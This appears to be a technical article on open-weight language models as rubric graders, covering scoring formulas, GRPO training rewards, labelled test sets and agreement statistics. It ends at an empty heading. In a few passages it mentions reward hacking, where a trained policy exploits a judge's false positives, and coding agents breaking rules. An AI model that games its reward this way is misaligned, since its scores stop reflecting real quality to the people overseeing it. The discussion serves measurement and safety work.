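# Open-weight language models as judges for rubric-based grading: measuring their reliability and deciding when it is too low for training rewards

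## How a language model grades an answer against a rubric

In rubric-based grading, someone writes a rubric, which is a list of things that a good answer to a question should contain and usually a few that it should not. A large language model acting as the judge checks a free-text answer against each item, and a formula turns the results into a score. Developers use these scores to compare models and as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

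A simple program can check a sum or run code against tests, but it cannot check advice to a patient or a long research report, which may be accurate and still leave out the most important point. Experts can grade such answers, but they are slow and expensive. Using a language model avoids much of the delay and expense, though every score then depends on how well the model judges.

### Rubrics, criteria and verdicts

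A rubric is a written list of criteria for one question or task, each a single statement that an answer either meets or does not meet. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to educational measurement and ask that each criterion be explicit, independent of the others and checkable on its own. A criterion usually has a numerical weight that sets how much it counts, and a negative weight marks a fault. In HealthBench, a widely used medical benchmark, criteria carry between −10 and 10 points, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026). Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, instead used four labels with fixed weights: 1.0 for "essential", 0.7 for "important", 0.3 for "optional" and 0.9 for "pitfall".

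The judge receives the question, the answer and a criterion, and returns a verdict of "met" or "not met". This task is narrower than deciding whether the answer is good. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks a coding assistant to paste a secret key from a file. The assistant rightly refuses, but its explanation reveals a rule from its confidential instructions. The criterion was that the assistant should not quote or paraphrase those instructions, so the judge should have returned "not met" even though the refusal was sensible, but it returned "met".

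Negative criteria need care because "met" means the answer has a flaw. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) instruct their judges to report whether the statement holds, regardless of what that implies about quality. A concise answer therefore gets "not met" on the criterion "Is overly verbose", and the scoring formula gives it credit for that verdict.

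A judge can grade all the criteria in one request or each in a separate request, and both methods produce a list of verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues send the whole rubric at once and get back a verdict and a short explanation for every criterion. The open-source grading software described in *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) makes a separate request for each criterion.

### From verdicts to a score

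Mahmoud and colleagues combine the verdicts as follows. Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 if not. The score is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

An answer earns points when it meets a criterion with a positive weight or avoids the fault described by a criterion with a negative weight. In both cases, the points equal the absolute value of the weight. The score is the total points earned divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, so it is always between 0 and 1.

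Suppose the question is what to do about a small burn on the hand from a kettle, and the answer reads: "Hold it under cool running water for twenty minutes. Take off any rings, then cover the burn loosely with cling film. Don't put butter on it. See a doctor if you're worried." An invented rubric with five criteria might give this result:

| Criterion | Weight | Correct verdict | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
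| Says to cool the burn under running water | 5 | met | 5 |
| Names at least one specific sign that calls for medical care | 4 | not met | 0 |
| Says to cover the burn with a clean, non-stick covering | 3 | met | 3 |
| Says to remove rings or other tight items | 2 | met | 2 |
| Recommends putting butter or ice on the burn | −6 | not met | 6 |

The answer earns 16 of 20 points, a score of 0.80. If the judge's only mistake is to accept "see a doctor if you're worried" as a specific sign, the score rises to 1.00. If instead it notices the word "butter" but misses the "don't" and marks the fault as present, the score falls to 0.50. One wrong verdict moves the score by that criterion's share of the total weight, so each verdict matters more when the rubric is short or the weights are uneven. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that HealthBench has a median of 11 criteria per conversation. With 11 equal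 weights, one error would shift the score by about 0.09.

Other formulas treat negative weights differently. Autorubric subtracts the weight of a fault when it is present, divides by the positive weights alone, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. Under that rule the burn answer scores 10 out of 14, or 0.71, and the mistake about butter lowers the score by 0.43 instead of 0.30. An empty answer has no faults, so it scores 0 under Autorubric's rule but 0.30 under the formula above. HealthBench also includes negative points in the sum, but it lets the score for a single conversation fall below zero and clips only the average over all conversations. Gunjal and colleagues avoid the issue by phrasing pitfalls positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), so that every weight is positive and the score is a plain weighted average. The training rubrics of Mahmoud and colleagues also happened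 to contain only positive weights, so their formula gives the same average. Two studies that both report "rubric scores" may therefore be using different scales, which makes a score hard to interpret without its formula.

### Criterion verdicts, ratings and comparisons

A judge can give a verdict on one criterion, rate an answer on an ordered scale, or compare two answers and pick the better one.

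A rating records how well an answer meets a criterion, while a yes-or-no verdict records only whether it does. Some scales describe every level in writing, like the 1-to-5 rubrics in *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023). Others give only the numbers, as when a judge is asked to rate an answer from 1 to 10. It can be hard to decide what separates a 3 from a 4. When Rao and Callison-Burch tested a judge on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, it matched the reference labels (the verdicts or ratings taken as correct) 87% of the time on factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion. On four criteria with ordered levels, it matched exactly only 38% to 58% of the time, but it was within one level in at least 85% of cases. The test included only one yes-or-no criterion, so it can't establish that such criteria are easier in general, but it does show how often a judge can miss by one level on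 a scale.

Comparing two answers suits questions of overall preference, where people find it easier to say which answer they like than to give either a mark. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) points out that comparison scales badly, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models being compared. It also notes that ratings of single answers are likely to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) raises another concern for training, which is that a comparison collapses all the criteria into one preference, whereas criterion verdicts keep them separate. Comparing the total scores of two answers still gives a preference when one is needed.

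A judge can also use the whole rubric to give a single rating. In one variant of their method, Gunjal and colleagues showed the judge all the criteria and asked for a rating from 1 to 10, leaving the judge to weigh them. This gave better results overall than adding up separate verdicts with hand-set weights. However, nobody can see which criterion produced the rating, so a wrong rating is much harder to trace than a wrong verdict on a single criterion.

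### What open weights change

A language model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training. They are unrelated to the weights in a rubric. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. A proprietary model runs only on its owner's service, and users pay for each request.

The most obvious difference between open-weight and proprietary judges is cost per verdict, and either kind can be cheaper. Kim and colleagues estimated in 2023 that grading 1,000 items for each of four models in four sizes could cost over $2,000 with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Running an open-weight judge means paying for hardware instead, which saves money when the judge is small or the hardware is in steady use. A large open-weight judge may still cost more than a cheap proprietary one. Mahmoud and colleagues found the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B substantially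 more expensive to run than OpenAI's proprietary GPT-4o-mini.

Control over the model version matters more for anyone who needs to repeat a measurement. A provider can update or withdraw a proprietary model, so a score from March may be impossible to reproduce in September. A downloaded copy does not change. The prompt and the software that runs the model still can, but the user controls both. With a downloaded copy, the user can also grade patient records or unreleased exam questions without sending them to another company.

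Open weights also let researchers inspect the judge's internal computations before it writes anything. Xie and colleagues measured the probabilities that a model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as the next word, which give a graded signal rather than a two-valued verdict. They also trained a small classifier on the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while processing the text. Some proprietary services return a few word probabilities, but reading hidden states generally requires access to the model itself.

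Open-weight models vary widely in how accurately they judge whether an answer meets a rubric's criteria. Peng and colleagues tested 18 models on criteria for research reports and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met criteria accepted and the share of unmet criteria rejected. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 came second with 92.2%, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also open-weight, scored 51.6%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar spread on medical answers when they compared verdicts with the majority vote of three stronger models. GPT-OSS-120B matched the majority 92% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 83%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B only 62%. Size alone doesn't explain the spread, since the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B reached 90%. Each candidate judge therefore needs its own test.

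### Scoring models and rewarding them

Researchers can use a judge's verdicts to measure how well models perform. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results, covers 3,474 summaries and 41,180 criteria, 12,218 of which describe content to avoid. GPT-4.1, a proprietary model, judged each criterion in a separate request. Judging errors in such a study can bias the result, but they don't change the summaries.

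During training, the model being trained, known as the policy, moves towards whatever the judge credits, including what it credits by mistake. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the reward rises but the quality it was meant to measure does not. Training also requires far more grading. Mahmoud and colleagues trained on 12,519 medical questions, went through them five times and sampled 16 answers to each question on every pass. That comes to about a million answers in one run, each graded against a full rubric, so a cheap judge is appealing.

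The usual training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question, the policy writes a group of answers, and the judge's verdicts give each answer $i$ a reward $r_i$. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from $r_i$ and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the answer's advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean}(r))/\text{std}(r)$. If four answers to the burn question score 0.80, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.20, the average is 0.50 and the advantages are about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training then makes every word of the first answer more likely and every word of the last less likely. Limits on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model keep these changes moderate. The group average replaces a second network that older methods train to predict the expected reward, which saves memory.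 It also means that each answer's advantage depends on the other answers in its group, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as the reason GRPO often uses many more answers per question than those methods do.

### From GPT-4 as a judge to rubrics as rewards

In June 2023, Zheng and colleagues argued for using language models as judges. They compared GPT-4's preferences between pairs of chatbot answers with people's preferences and found agreement above 80%, about as high as between two people. GPT-4 is a proprietary model, and it chose the better answer overall, without a rubric for each question.

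Prometheus followed in October 2023 as an open alternative. Kim and colleagues trained Llama-2-Chat, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters, on 100,000 answers with feedback and ratings that GPT-4 had generated under 1,000 rubrics. When the judge also received a reference answer for comparison, Prometheus's ratings on 45 rubrics had a correlation of 0.897 with human ratings, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4. Its successor, *Prometheus 2* (2024), could also compare two answers.

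The rubrics in that work described general qualities of an answer. HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025, has a separate rubric for every conversation. According to *Medmarks* (2026), it contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, the work of 262 physicians from 60 countries. With rubrics this specific, a grader can catch an omission that matters for one patient but would be irrelevant for another.

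Gunjal and colleagues turned such rubrics into rewards in July 2025. Because physicians' time is scarce, they had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each question from a reference answer, then used GRPO to train a model with 7 billion parameters. The best variant scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a model trained on 1-to-10 ratings alone. However, GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training rewards and the HealthBench scores, so part of that gain could reflect biases specific to that judge. The smaller gain of 7% on GPQA-Diamond is harder to explain that way, because its multiple-choice science questions have fixed answers. By 2026 researchers were studying the judges themselves, and Peng and colleagues spent about 500 hours of skilled human work labelling 2,458 verdicts to test them.

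## Building the labelled sample that the judge is tested on

A developer tests a judge by comparing its verdicts with reference labels for the same answers. Trained annotators, experts such as physicians, or stronger language models can supply these labels. The test can be no more accurate than its labels, because a wrong label counts against a judge that was right and in favour of one that made the same mistake.

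Peng and colleagues describe in detail how they made their benchmark, RuVerBench, and most of their steps can be used for a smaller test. Each RuVerBench instance consists of one output from a language model, one criterion and a human label. In 1,615 of the 2,458 instances, the output is a research report. In the other 843, it is the full record of a coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task.

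### Choosing answers like those the judge will grade

A judge that does well on one model's answers may do badly on another's. Xie and colleagues trained a classifier on the hidden states of the open-weight Qwen3-1.7B to act as a judge. Each of their science questions had two answers, the dataset's reference answer and one from Qwen3-4B. On new questions with the same two kinds of answer, the classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.835. (Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and weights "met" and "not met" verdicts equally.) When the researchers added answers from two other model families to those questions, the score fell to 0.741. The new answers were probably harder to judge, because two untrained ways of getting verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B also lost 0.025 and 0.049. Both methods started from much lower scores, however, and lost far less than the classifier did.

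A judge that will supply training rewards has to grade the policy's answers. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore tested their candidate judges on answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model they were about to train, gave to 2,000 prompts from the training set. A sample collected before training represents the policy's early answers better than its later ones. In their medical run with the weaker judge, the average answer grew to about four times its original length. To measure the judge's error rate late in training, a developer also has to label answers from later versions of the policy.

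A judge that will compare many models needs to be tested on answers from many models. Peng and colleagues took their coding records from four models and ranked their 18 judges separately on each model's records. The correlations between these rankings ran from 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 means an identical order. Some judges moved up or down depending on which model produced the answers, but the order stayed broadly the same.

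### Removing criteria that nobody can decide

Some criteria have no correct verdict. Before labelling, Peng and colleagues audited 300 criteria from existing datasets to find out why, then removed criteria that asked for a personal preference, depended on information the labeller would not have, or combined several independent conditions. One criterion required "the most up-to-date information" without specifying a date or a source, so two careful people could reach opposite verdicts. About 6% of the source criteria were ambiguous or unverifiable in this way.

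This cleaning makes the labels more reliable, but it also makes the test easier than ordinary use, where the judge still has to grade vague criteria. A developer who drops such criteria from the test should also drop them from the rubrics used in practice. Otherwise the measured accuracy applies to only part of what the judge does.

Rubrics written by experts need the same check. For *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese health care and traced more than a third of the problems they corrected to the original rubrics. One criterion read, in full, "Uses heavily technical terms like." Another awarded 10 points to an answer that "incorrectly" says an unknown herbal mix cannot definitely cure migraines, although that statement is correct. Labellers who follow the wording of such a criterion will disagree with those who follow its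 evident intention, and more training will not resolve the disagreement.

### Labelling twice and settling the disagreements

Peng and colleagues tested four professional teams for labelling the research reports and five for the coding records, then chose the most accurate team in each group. Both chosen teams scored above 90% on the pilot items. The researchers then reviewed the pilot errors with them and clarified the instructions wherever the same mistake kept coming up.

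The labelling instructions settle in advance the points on which careful people disagree. Labellers mark a criterion "met" only if the output contains positive evidence for it, not merely because they see no obvious violation. A paraphrase counts unless the criterion demands exact words or figures. A criterion with several mandatory parts is met only if all of them hold. An agent's plan to run a test does not count as running it. Labellers flag unclear items instead of guessing.

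The hired teams and a group inside the project then separately labelled the whole benchmark, without seeing each other's labels or any judge's verdicts. They agreed on 90.4% of the items. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.808. For each of the roughly 235 disagreements, the researchers rechecked the evidence and set a final label. The 500 hours of labelling average about 12 minutes per item, and the researchers value them at about $24,500. Much of that time was spent reading, since the average coding record is 49,400 tokens (word fragments) long.

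Comparing each group's labels with the final labels shows roughly how accurate a single round of labelling would have been. The hired teams reached a balanced accuracy of 95.4% on reports and 94.8% on coding. The internal group reached 93.6% and 86.2%, so a developer who relied on it alone would have tested coding judges against rather poor labels. The best judges scored 94.7% and 89.4%, above the internal group and below the hired teams in both domains. The comparison slightly favours the human groups, because their own labels went into the final ones. When both groups made the same mistake, nobody rechecked it, so it remains in the final labels.

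### Why physicians' disagreement limits a judge's score

Medical labels are much less consistent. The HealthBench team collected 60,896 labels from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. About 94% of the cases have exactly two labels, so most disagreements are one-to-one ties. The HealthBench paper reports a macro-F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1 as the judge.

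Disagreement caps the score of any judge that faces these unsettled labels. Suppose that every case has two labels. When they differ, either verdict matches one label and contradicts the other. Even a judge that is right on every unanimous case can therefore match no more than

$$1 - \frac{0.225}{2} = 0.8875$$

or about 89% of the labels. Two physicians agree with each other on only 77.5% of cases, because a split counts as a complete miss between them and as half a match for the judge. A judge can therefore exceed the agreement between two physicians without being a better grader than either.

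The same reasoning gives a rough ceiling for macro-F1. Since 77% of the labels are "met", 1,000 cases would include about 657 with two "met" labels, 118 with two "not met" labels and 225 with one of each. Two physicians would then score about 0.68 against each other. A judge that is right on every unanimous case would score between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on how it decides the split ones. *Does the Citation Matter?* reports 0.681 between physicians, close to the 0.68 estimate, and 0.707 for GPT-4.1 in a random sample of 3,000 HealthBench examples.

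Physician disagreement seems to explain only part of GPT-4.1's shortfall, though Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that it explains the score better than a limitation of the model does. Disagreement puts a score near 1 out of reach, but GPT-4.1's 0.709 is well below 0.80, so on these pooled figures the model must also have made mistakes on cases where the physicians agreed.

Replacing a few physicians would not have reduced disagreement much. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute only 2.4% of the variation in labels to some physicians being stricter than others, and removing the votes of seven outliers changed the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Missing information had a larger effect. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% when nothing was. Filling gaps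 in the questions should therefore improve the labels somewhat, although these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician labelled the same case twice, so we can't tell from these data how often physicians would contradict themselves. Repeating some items in a pilot would let us measure this.

### When a judge scores above one person

In JHealthBench-L, two physicians graded the same answers and agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria, with a kappa of 0.512 and a macro-F1 of 0.756. Hisada and colleagues settled the disagreements in a physician-led review and tested nine judge configurations against the final labels. The best configuration reached a macro-F1 of 0.851, below the physicians' own scores of 0.858 and 0.898 against the same labels, though the physicians' grades had helped to form those labels. The earlier 0.756 is not comparable with these scores because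 it measures the physicians' agreement with each other.

The physicians may have disagreed partly because they were rushed. The budget allowed each reviewer 15 minutes per conversation to review about 13 criteria and grade an answer against them. On 412 cases from the original English benchmark, where nobody had resolved the physicians' disagreements, judges scored 0.667 to 0.674, while physicians scored 0.728 against each other. So whether a judge appears better than a physician can depend on which labels serve as the reference.

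Comparing a judge with human labellers is fairer when each person is scored against a reference that excludes their own labels. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), three senior physicians independently labelled 1,296 criteria on 159 answers. The open-weight judge GPT-OSS-120B reached a macro-F1 of 0.930 against the physicians' majority label. The physicians averaged 0.904 when each was scored against the other two, with a fourth deciding where those two disagreed.

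The 95% intervals overlap (0.915 to 0.945 for the judge, 0.888 to 0.919 for the physicians), so the judge was about as accurate as one physician on this material. A small lead for the judge would not be surprising, because a majority vote removes many individual mistakes, and a judge that makes few mistakes can match the majority more closely than a typical physician does. All the answers came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the result may not hold for answers from other models.

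### Labels from stronger models

People can label only a limited number of examples, so many researchers use a stronger model instead. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4o produce all 25,008 labels in PointRubric, their general-purpose test set. GPT-4o's verdicts were a suitable target because they wanted to know whether a small judge could replace an expensive one. But when GPT-4o is wrong and the small judge is right, scoring against these labels counts the small judge's verdict as an error.

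To check GPT-4o, a person labelled 600 criteria on 100 answers without seeing its verdicts. The two agreed on 90.9% of the decisions by weight. Each rubric has two hard requirements and four softer criteria, such as clarity or completeness, and each hard requirement counts three times as much as a softer criterion. Most disagreements concerned the softer criteria, so the unweighted agreement must be lower and could be as low as 85%. GPT-4o also wrote about two thirds of the answers in PointRubric, and half of all the answers were designed to be excellent or poor. Excellent and poor answers are probably easier to label than the middling ones that a policy often produces.

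Mahmoud and colleagues chose GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all proprietary, as their panel of three stronger models. Each matched the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. Because models can agree and still be wrong, the researchers also compared them with medical and science experts on 100 prompts per field, with about 3,200 labels in each field. The panel members' macro-F1 scores ranged from 0.794 to 0.813. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the judges the panel was meant to check, scored in the same range. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.763 in medicine and 0.745 in science.

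Measured against human labels, then, the panel was no more accurate than the better of the two training judges. GPT-OSS-120B disagrees with the panel on about 8% of criteria, and the panel may be wrong in some of those cases. There is better evidence that GPT-4o-mini is weak, because it does poorly against both the experts and the panel. The experts had labelled answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo under different rubrics, so this check supports the panel's general competence but does not measure its accuracy on the answers produced in training. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore treat the panel as a stronger reference and not as the truth.

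Model-made labels are most useful when people also label a random sample of the same answers. A panel of models can label thousands of verdicts cheaply, and a few hundred human labels are then enough to estimate how often the panel is wrong. Oversampling the cases where the judge and panel disagree is also useful, because human labels on those cases show whether the judge's apparent errors are real.

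### How many verdicts a test needs

If a judge agrees with the labels on a share $p$ of $n$ independent verdicts, the 95% confidence interval for its agreement rate is about $p \pm 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 90% agreement on 1,000 verdicts, the margin is 1.9 percentage points on either side.

However, verdicts on the same answer are not independent, because a judge that misreads a key sentence may get several criteria wrong at once. With $m$ verdicts per answer and a correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, the variance grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. For 8 verdicts per answer and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.4, so the 1,000 verdicts carry about as much information as 420 independent ones, and the margin widens to 2.9 points.

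Developers rarely know this correlation, but they can avoid estimating it by resampling whole items. Zhao and colleagues drew 159 items at random from their 159, allowing repeats and keeping all the verdicts on each item together, then recalculated macro-F1. They did this 5,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If a question has several answers, the resampling should keep those together too, because they share a rubric and its ambiguities.

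Hisada and colleagues resampled whole conversations in the same way. For their 997 verdicts on 77 conversations, the best judge's interval ran from 0.826 to 0.874. The interval for its lead over the runner-up ran from −0.022 to 0.024, so the sample was too small to show which of the two was better. Results for parts of a sample are even less certain. Zhao and colleagues' interval for criteria about applying medical evidence to a patient is almost four times as wide as their overall interval.

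The rarer verdict often determines how large the sample must be. In the coding part of RuVerBench, 698 labels are "met" and only 145 are "not met", so a judge that always answered "met" would agree with 83% of them and catch no failures. The false-positive rate, which is the share of unmet criteria that the judge marks as met, matters especially in training, where the policy earns reward from each such mistake. This rate can be estimated only from the 145 unmet labels. If it is around 15%, the margin of error is about 6 points, even before any allowance for related verdicts. Halving that margin would take four times as many unmet labels, or 580, which would require about 3,400 labels in total with the same mix.

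Adding answers that are likely to fail, such as those from weaker models, is a less expensive way to collect examples of unmet criteria. But the sample then contains a larger share of unmet criteria than in actual use, so overall agreement on it poorly predicts agreement in use. The judge's error rates, calculated separately for met and unmet criteria, remain usable if the added failures resemble those it will grade. If the added failures are much easier to spot, the judge will look more accurate than it is.

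### Keeping a test part aside

A developer who uses labels to choose a judge, revise its prompt or set a threshold needs separate labels to test the final judge. Xie and colleagues divided PointRubric by question, with 417 questions for training, 104 for choosing settings and 521 for the final test. If they had divided it by answer, the same question and rubric could have appeared in both the training and test sets, and a trained judge could have scored well by memorising them.

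Hisada and colleagues fixed their selection rule before they compared any judges, so that the results could not influence the rule. It specified the main measure, how far a judge could fall behind the best and still qualify, and a preference for models that they could run themselves. But they used the same 997 verdicts to choose the winner and to report its score. The highest of nine scores is usually partly due to luck, so the winner would probably score slightly below 0.851 on a fresh sample.

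## Computing agreement, F1 and related measures

Compared with its reference label, each yes-or-no verdict from a judge is a true positive, false positive, true negative or false negative, and every common measure for such verdicts is calculated from these four counts. The measures differ in how they weigh false positives against false negatives. Most also depend on the share of criteria in the sample that are met, so the same judge can get very different scores on two samples.

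### The four counts

Suppose a sample holds 1,000 verdicts, and the answers truly meet 700 of the criteria. The judge accepts 665 of those 700 but also accepts 150 of the 300 that the answers do not meet. A confusion matrix is a table that counts the judge's verdicts against the correct ones.

| | Judge marks "met" | Judge marks "not met" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly met | 665 true positives (TP) | 35 false negatives (FN) | 700 |
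| Truly not met | 150 false positives (FP) | 150 true negatives (TN) | 300 |
| Total | 815 | 185 | 1,000 |

"Truly met" means met according to the reference labels, which also contain errors. "Positive" means only that the verdict is "met", so when a criterion describes a fault, a true positive is a correctly identified fault.

Two rates describe how the judge treats each kind of criterion:

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{665}{700} = 0.95 \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} = \frac{150}{300} = 0.50$$

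This judge seldom overlooks something the answer contains, but it accepts half of what it should reject.

### The measures and their formulas

Agreement, which many papers call accuracy, is the share of verdicts that match the labels:

$$\text{Agreement} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN} = \frac{815}{1000} = 0.815$$

An F1 score describes one class of verdict at a time. It is the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the judge's "met" verdicts are right, here 665 of 815) and recall (how many of the truly met criteria it finds, here 665 of 700). The same calculation works for "not met":

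$$F1_{\text{met}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN} = 0.878 \qquad F1_{\text{not met}} = \frac{2\,TN}{2\,TN+FP+FN} = 0.619$$

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for "met" and "unmet", 0.748. The F1 score for "met" does not count true negatives, so it would stay at 0.878 if the judge correctly rejected another thousand unmet criteria. If a paper reports "F1" without naming the class, the number could be the score for either class or the macro-F1.

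Balanced accuracy and Youden's J use only the two rates:

$$\text{Balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{TPR}+(1-\text{FPR})}{2} = 0.725 \qquad J = \text{TPR}-\text{FPR} = 0.45$$

They carry the same information, since $J$ is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, and they always rank judges in the same order.

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that would arise by chance if the judge gave out "met" as often as it does now, but without regard to the answers. In the example the labels are "met" 70% of the time and the judge's verdicts 81.5% of the time, so

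$$p_e = 0.700\times0.815 + 0.300\times0.185 = 0.626 \qquad \kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e} = \frac{0.815-0.626}{1-0.626} = 0.505$$

A useful comparison is a judge that ignores the answers and always returns "met".

| Measure | Example judge | Always "met" |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.815 | 0.700 |
| F1 for "met" | 0.878 | 0.824 |
| F1 for "not met" | 0.619 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.748 | 0.412 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.725 | 0.500 |
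| Cohen's kappa | 0.505 | 0 |
| Youden's J | 0.45 | 0 |

The constant judge, which reads nothing, scores only 0.05 lower than the example judge on F1 for "met". *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large evaluation of judge models, uses the term "kappa deflation" for agreement minus kappa. Kappa deflation is 0.31 for the example judge and 0.70 for the constant judge.

### How the share of met criteria changes the figures

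If $p$ is the share of criteria that are truly met, agreement equals $p\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-p)(1-\text{FPR})$. This is the average of the judge's accuracy on met and unmet criteria, weighted by how common each kind is. In the next table, the example judge's TPR stays at 0.95 and its FPR at 0.50, and only $p$ changes.

| Share truly met | Agreement | Macro-F1 | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
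| 90% | 0.905 | 0.730 | 0.460 | 0.725 |
| 70% | 0.815 | 0.748 | 0.505 | 0.725 |
| 50% | 0.725 | 0.710 | 0.450 | 0.725 |
| 30% | 0.635 | 0.633 | 0.341 | 0.725 |
| 10% | 0.545 | 0.479 | 0.151 | 0.725 |

Agreement falls by 36 points although the judge has not changed. Macro-F1 and kappa peak at an intermediate share of met criteria, then drop steeply as met criteria become rare. When 50% of criteria are met, agreement equals balanced accuracy and kappa equals $J$.

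Real benchmarks cover much of this range. In RuVerBench, answers meet 83% of the coding criteria but only 39% of those for research reports. A judge that marked every criterion as met would have a balanced accuracy of 50% on both, which is why Peng and colleagues chose this measure. They calculate it for each of four categories of criterion per domain and average the four scores, so a small category has as much influence as a large one. The 145 unmet coding criteria average about 36 per category, and in a category with that many, wrongly accepting one lowers the category's score by about 1.4 points.

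When two studies report enough detail, their scores can be roughly corrected for differences in the share of criteria met. Zhao and colleagues tested a judge that reached a macro-F1 of 0.930 on data where about 27% of criteria were met, a share inferred from their F1 scores. On HealthBench, 77% of the labels are "met", and GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. If the first judge kept its error rates at HealthBench's share, its macro-F1 would be between 0.86 and 0.92, depending on how its 71 errors divide between false positives and false negatives. The difference in shares therefore explains only a small part of the gap. The rest must come from differences in the judges, the answers and the labels, including disagreements among HealthBench's physicians.

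Balanced accuracy also needs care when compared across benchmarks. It is unaffected by the mix of positive and negative labels only if the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates stay the same, and the same judge will have a higher false-positive rate on a benchmark full of near misses.

### Kappa when one verdict is rare

Zhao and colleagues' study included one group of criteria on clinical calculations and another on dangerous errors that an answer might contain. The judge agreed with the physicians almost equally often on the two groups, at 97.5% and 98.0%, but kappa was 0.937 for calculations and 0.813 for dangerous errors. More than a quarter of the calculation criteria were met, while the published figures imply that only about 17 of the 297 dangerous-error criteria were, which put chance agreement on dangerous errors near 89%.

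Statisticians call this pattern the kappa paradox, and some researchers discount low kappa values because of it. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests judges on rule-breaking by coding agents, reports a kappa of 0.85 for Gemini-3-Flash on violations involving file reading and values as low as −0.02 on other kinds. Based on an inspection of the judges' reasoning, it attributes most of the negative values to how rare those violations are.

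Rarity can shrink kappa, but it cannot turn a useful judge's kappa negative. The numerator of kappa works out as

$$p_o - p_e = 2\,p\,(1-p)\,J$$

so kappa is negative only when $J$ is negative, that is, when the judge marks "met" more often on unmet criteria than on met ones. Take 1,000 verdicts with 10 real violations, and a judge that misses all 10 and flags 10 innocent cases. Agreement is 98% and kappa is −0.01, and the judge has found nothing it was meant to find. The legitimate doubt concerns sample size, because ten violations are too few to establish that the judge would miss the next ten. In Zhao and colleagues' data, too, the lower kappa partly reflects real misses, as the figures imply that the judge overlooked about 3 of the 17 dangerous errors.

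*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) drops kappa for its lopsided samples and reports two other measures alongside agreement. The first, prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), is $2p_o-1$, which only rescales agreement. The second, Gwet's AC1, uses the kappa formula with a different chance term, $p_e = 2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share of "met" across the two raters. AC1 is 0.98 in the example with ten missed violations and 0.60 for the judge that always returns "met" on the 1,000-verdict sample. Neither measure shows whether a judge fails on the rare class.

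AC1 is better suited to measuring whether two raters agree that nearly everything is acceptable. In *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) had two physicians check the patient descriptions in a new medical benchmark. One approved 97.95% of them and the other approved all of them. AC1 is 0.979, which fairly describes their near-unanimity, whereas kappa is 0, as it is whenever one rater gives every item the same answer.

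*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside the chance-corrected figures, so readers can see when skewed labels may explain a low corrected value. Publishing the four counts is even better because readers can then calculate whichever measure they need.

### Choosing between two judges

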